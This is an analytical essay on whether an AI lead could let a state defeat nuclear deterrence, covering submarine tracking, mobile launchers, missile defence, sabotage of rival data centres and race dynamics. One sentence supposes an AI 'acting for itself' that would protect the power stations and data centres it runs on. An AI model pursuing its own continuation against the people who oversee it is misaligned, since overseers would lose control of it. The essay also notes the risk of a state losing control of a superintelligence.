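A state has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses this concept to distinguish two kinds of AI advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could wreck a rival's power grid or defeat its army, but the rival could still retaliate. With a "strategic monopoly", it could remove that threat and dictate terms to everyone.

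An attacker would have to find and destroy the rival's weapons, stop anyone from ordering their use, or shoot down the missiles after launch. Hendrycks and colleagues mention possible technologies for each of these but don't assess how well they would work. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani considered similar possibilities in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and concluded that AI was unlikely to end nuclear deterrence.

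Submarines are the hardest to find. Radar and light barely penetrate seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but modern missile submarines are extremely quiet. AI can pick out faint patterns in data from many sensors, which might one day produce the "transparent ocean" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. But a sighting is soon out of date, because a submarine moving at only 5 knots could be anywhere within about 155,000 square kilometres after a day, and within nine times that area after three days. The attacker would have to track every submarine continuously, with sensors close enough to detect it, and the owner could respond with quieter boats and decoys.

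Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. In 1991, American-led forces made about 1,500 air strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles and their hiding places. An official American survey later found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Satellites and image recognition have improved greatly since then. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making nuclear forces much easier to destroy. Many launchers spend peacetime in known garrisons, where a surprise attack could catch them.

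The attacker still has a timing problem, because a missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away by then, which is far enough to survive most nuclear explosions. So the attacker would have to keep tracking each launcher and be able to redirect missiles in flight, or have weapons much nearer. Decoys would make tracking harder, and a hundred inflatable launchers cost very little compared with one missile.

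### Silencing the commanders

An attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate. The British government's tests in 2026 showed that AI systems have become very good at breaking into computer networks. But nuclear forces don't depend on ordinary office networks, and their designers have spent decades preparing for a sudden attack on the leadership.

Each new British prime minister writes letters by hand to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters are kept in safes aboard the submarines, so an intruder in London's computers couldn't change them. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if its leaders were dead, and Russia reportedly still has it.

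Some forces would be easier to stop from firing than others, since a crew that needs a code from headquarters can't fire without it. The attacker would have to know which crews need one. A commander could also take the loss of communications as the signal to open the safe.

### Shooting down what is left

If some missiles survived, the attacker would have to intercept them. In 2025, a panel of the American Physical Society, whose main case was a small attack by North Korea, estimated that countering ten solid-fuel missiles launched together would require roughly 16,000 interceptors in orbit. The number is so high because a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes and most of the interceptors are over other parts of the world at any moment.

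Ground-based interceptors have more time to act, but above the atmosphere a light balloon travels just like a heavy warhead, so the other side can hide its warheads among decoys.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence could overcome such limits through mass production. In a passage of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that Amadori and colleagues quote, he imagines robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. That roughly matches the panel's figure of 1,600 satellites per missile. At that rate, defending against China's 400 or so intercontinental missiles would take about 640,000 satellites. An economy run by robots might eventually build that many, but putting them in orbit would take many rocket launches, which everyone could see. The rival would have time to build more missiles, or cruise missiles that fly too low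 for the satellites to hit.

The technical evidence is therefore fairly reassuring about AI systems that improve sensors, software and production. It is much less informative about weapons that only a superintelligence could invent, and nobody can rule those out.

### Why nearly all is not enough

Suppose a country has 100 mobile missiles, and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the others:

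| Chance of destroying each missile | Average number left | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

Missile defence helps the attacker less than one might expect. If the attacker destroys 95% of the missiles on the ground and has a 90% chance of intercepting each one that remains, at least one will still get through about 39% of the time. In practice, the failures would probably be correlated. A new way of detecting submarines might have a flaw that makes it miss all of them, and the attacker can't rehearse the attack to find out.

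Attackers differ in how sure of success they would want to be. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) suggests that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so. Not every attacker has been that careful. Halder was willing to attack France with a 10% chance of success. An AI acting for itself might not care about cities, but it would care about the power stations and data centres it ran on, and a nuclear-armed state could target those instead.

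An AI advantage that was useless for conquest could still cause a nuclear war. The leading state might attack because it wrongly believed that it could win, perhaps persuaded by a forecast from an AI that had been right about everything else. If the other state fears that its weapons are becoming easy to find, it may prepare to launch them at the first warning, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that warnings may then become more ambiguous.

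Nuclear weapons also protect a country against conquest better than against smaller losses. Few governments would start a nuclear war over a damaged port or a stolen island. A country whose lead in AI let it dominate conflicts short of nuclear war could take one thing at a time, each too small to justify nuclear retaliation. Its rivals would try to keep it unsure which losses would make them retaliate. Both sides did this in the Cold War, and neither managed to dominate the other through small gains.

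### A lead of a few months

Aschenbrenner is the most confident of these writers that the leader would win. He thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI began to improve itself rapidly, because in that time the leader could go from roughly human-level systems to far superior ones. The resulting military advantage, he writes, would hold even against nuclear deterrents. He hopes the United States wouldn't have to use it. Once China saw it was going to lose the race, the United States could offer to share the benefits and leave China alone if China accepted limits on its AI.

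His argument depends on the leader turning better AI into weapons before the rival can follow. Suppose the leader gets superintelligence six months before its rival, and each then needs two years to build a system that can stop a nuclear attack. The leader would finish six months before the rival, and would have to disarm it, or at least threaten to, in that time. But the rival would have had two years to see what was coming and build more weapons. If superintelligence cut the building time to two months, the leader could finish before the rival had superintelligence.

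The main question is therefore how much of the work happens in the physical world. Aschenbrenner himself writes that older militaries would be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". If outclassing them takes years, a lead of a few months is probably too short, unless it grows during that time.

His proposed deal has a similar difficulty. China would have to be sure enough of losing to accept the offer, but not so frightened that it attacked first. It would also have to believe that the United States would keep its promise after gaining the power to break it.

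### Rivals who won't wait

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw the rival approaching a strategic monopoly. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government could begin by spying, then bribe insiders or secretly corrupt a model's training. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre itself.

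They think the leader couldn't do much to prevent this. No defence can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend building data centres far from cities, allowing inspections, and agreeing in advance which actions would lead to which kinds of sabotage.

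The historical evidence for this idea is mixed. The Stuxnet virus broke about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges without starting a war, but Iran replaced them. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It let China build the bomb.

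A more recent case makes attacks on nuclear powers look less unthinkable. In June 2025, Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia to damage some of its nuclear-capable bombers. Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But the two countries were already at war, and the attack left Russia's submarines and missiles intact.

Sabotage also requires the rival to recognise when to act. A data centre that trains a superintelligence may look much like one that answers customers' questions. If each model is only a little better than the last, no single model may seem worth a war, even though many small gains could add up to a decisive lead. A government that shares the critics' doubts that superintelligence would be decisive also has little reason to risk sabotage.

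### A race that may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue against the United States racing to build superintelligence, starting from two assumptions that supporters of a race often make. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments know this and act to protect themselves. If both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival, and might attack it before it was finished. They would hold back only if they didn't understand the danger, couldn't see the project, or thought they could win the race themselves.

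A state that avoided war would then have to keep control of a machine able to defeat the armed forces of great powers. If it succeeded, whoever commanded the machine could also use it at home, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that democracy would survive. A state with an 80% chance of avoiding each of these three dangers would have only about a 50% chance of avoiding all of them.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for each side whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would most like both to hold back, and races only because it fears that the other will. For example, suppose a country values the outcomes like this:

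| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 1 |

If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + 2*p*, so it should hold back whenever *p* is above one half. Inspections that raised its confidence from 40% to 60% would change its best choice from racing to holding back. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, it should race no matter how much it trusted the rival.

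So the argument depends on whether winning alone would be worse than mutual restraint. Aschenbrenner, who worries more about a Chinese victory and expects the winner to stay in control, would rate winning alone more highly. Katzke and Futerman are more convincing about the danger of war than about the ease of verifying an agreement. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but today's companies develop their most powerful models and their commercial products together.

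Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also oppose racing, partly because they doubt the first assumption. If a small lead wouldn't bring domination, there is less to gain from winning, while hurried development still raises the risk of accidents and nuclear war. The same doubt weakens Katzke and Futerman's warning, since rivals are less likely to attack a project that they expect to match within a few months. Governments would have to act on their estimates of the leader's chances of domination, which could be too high or too low.
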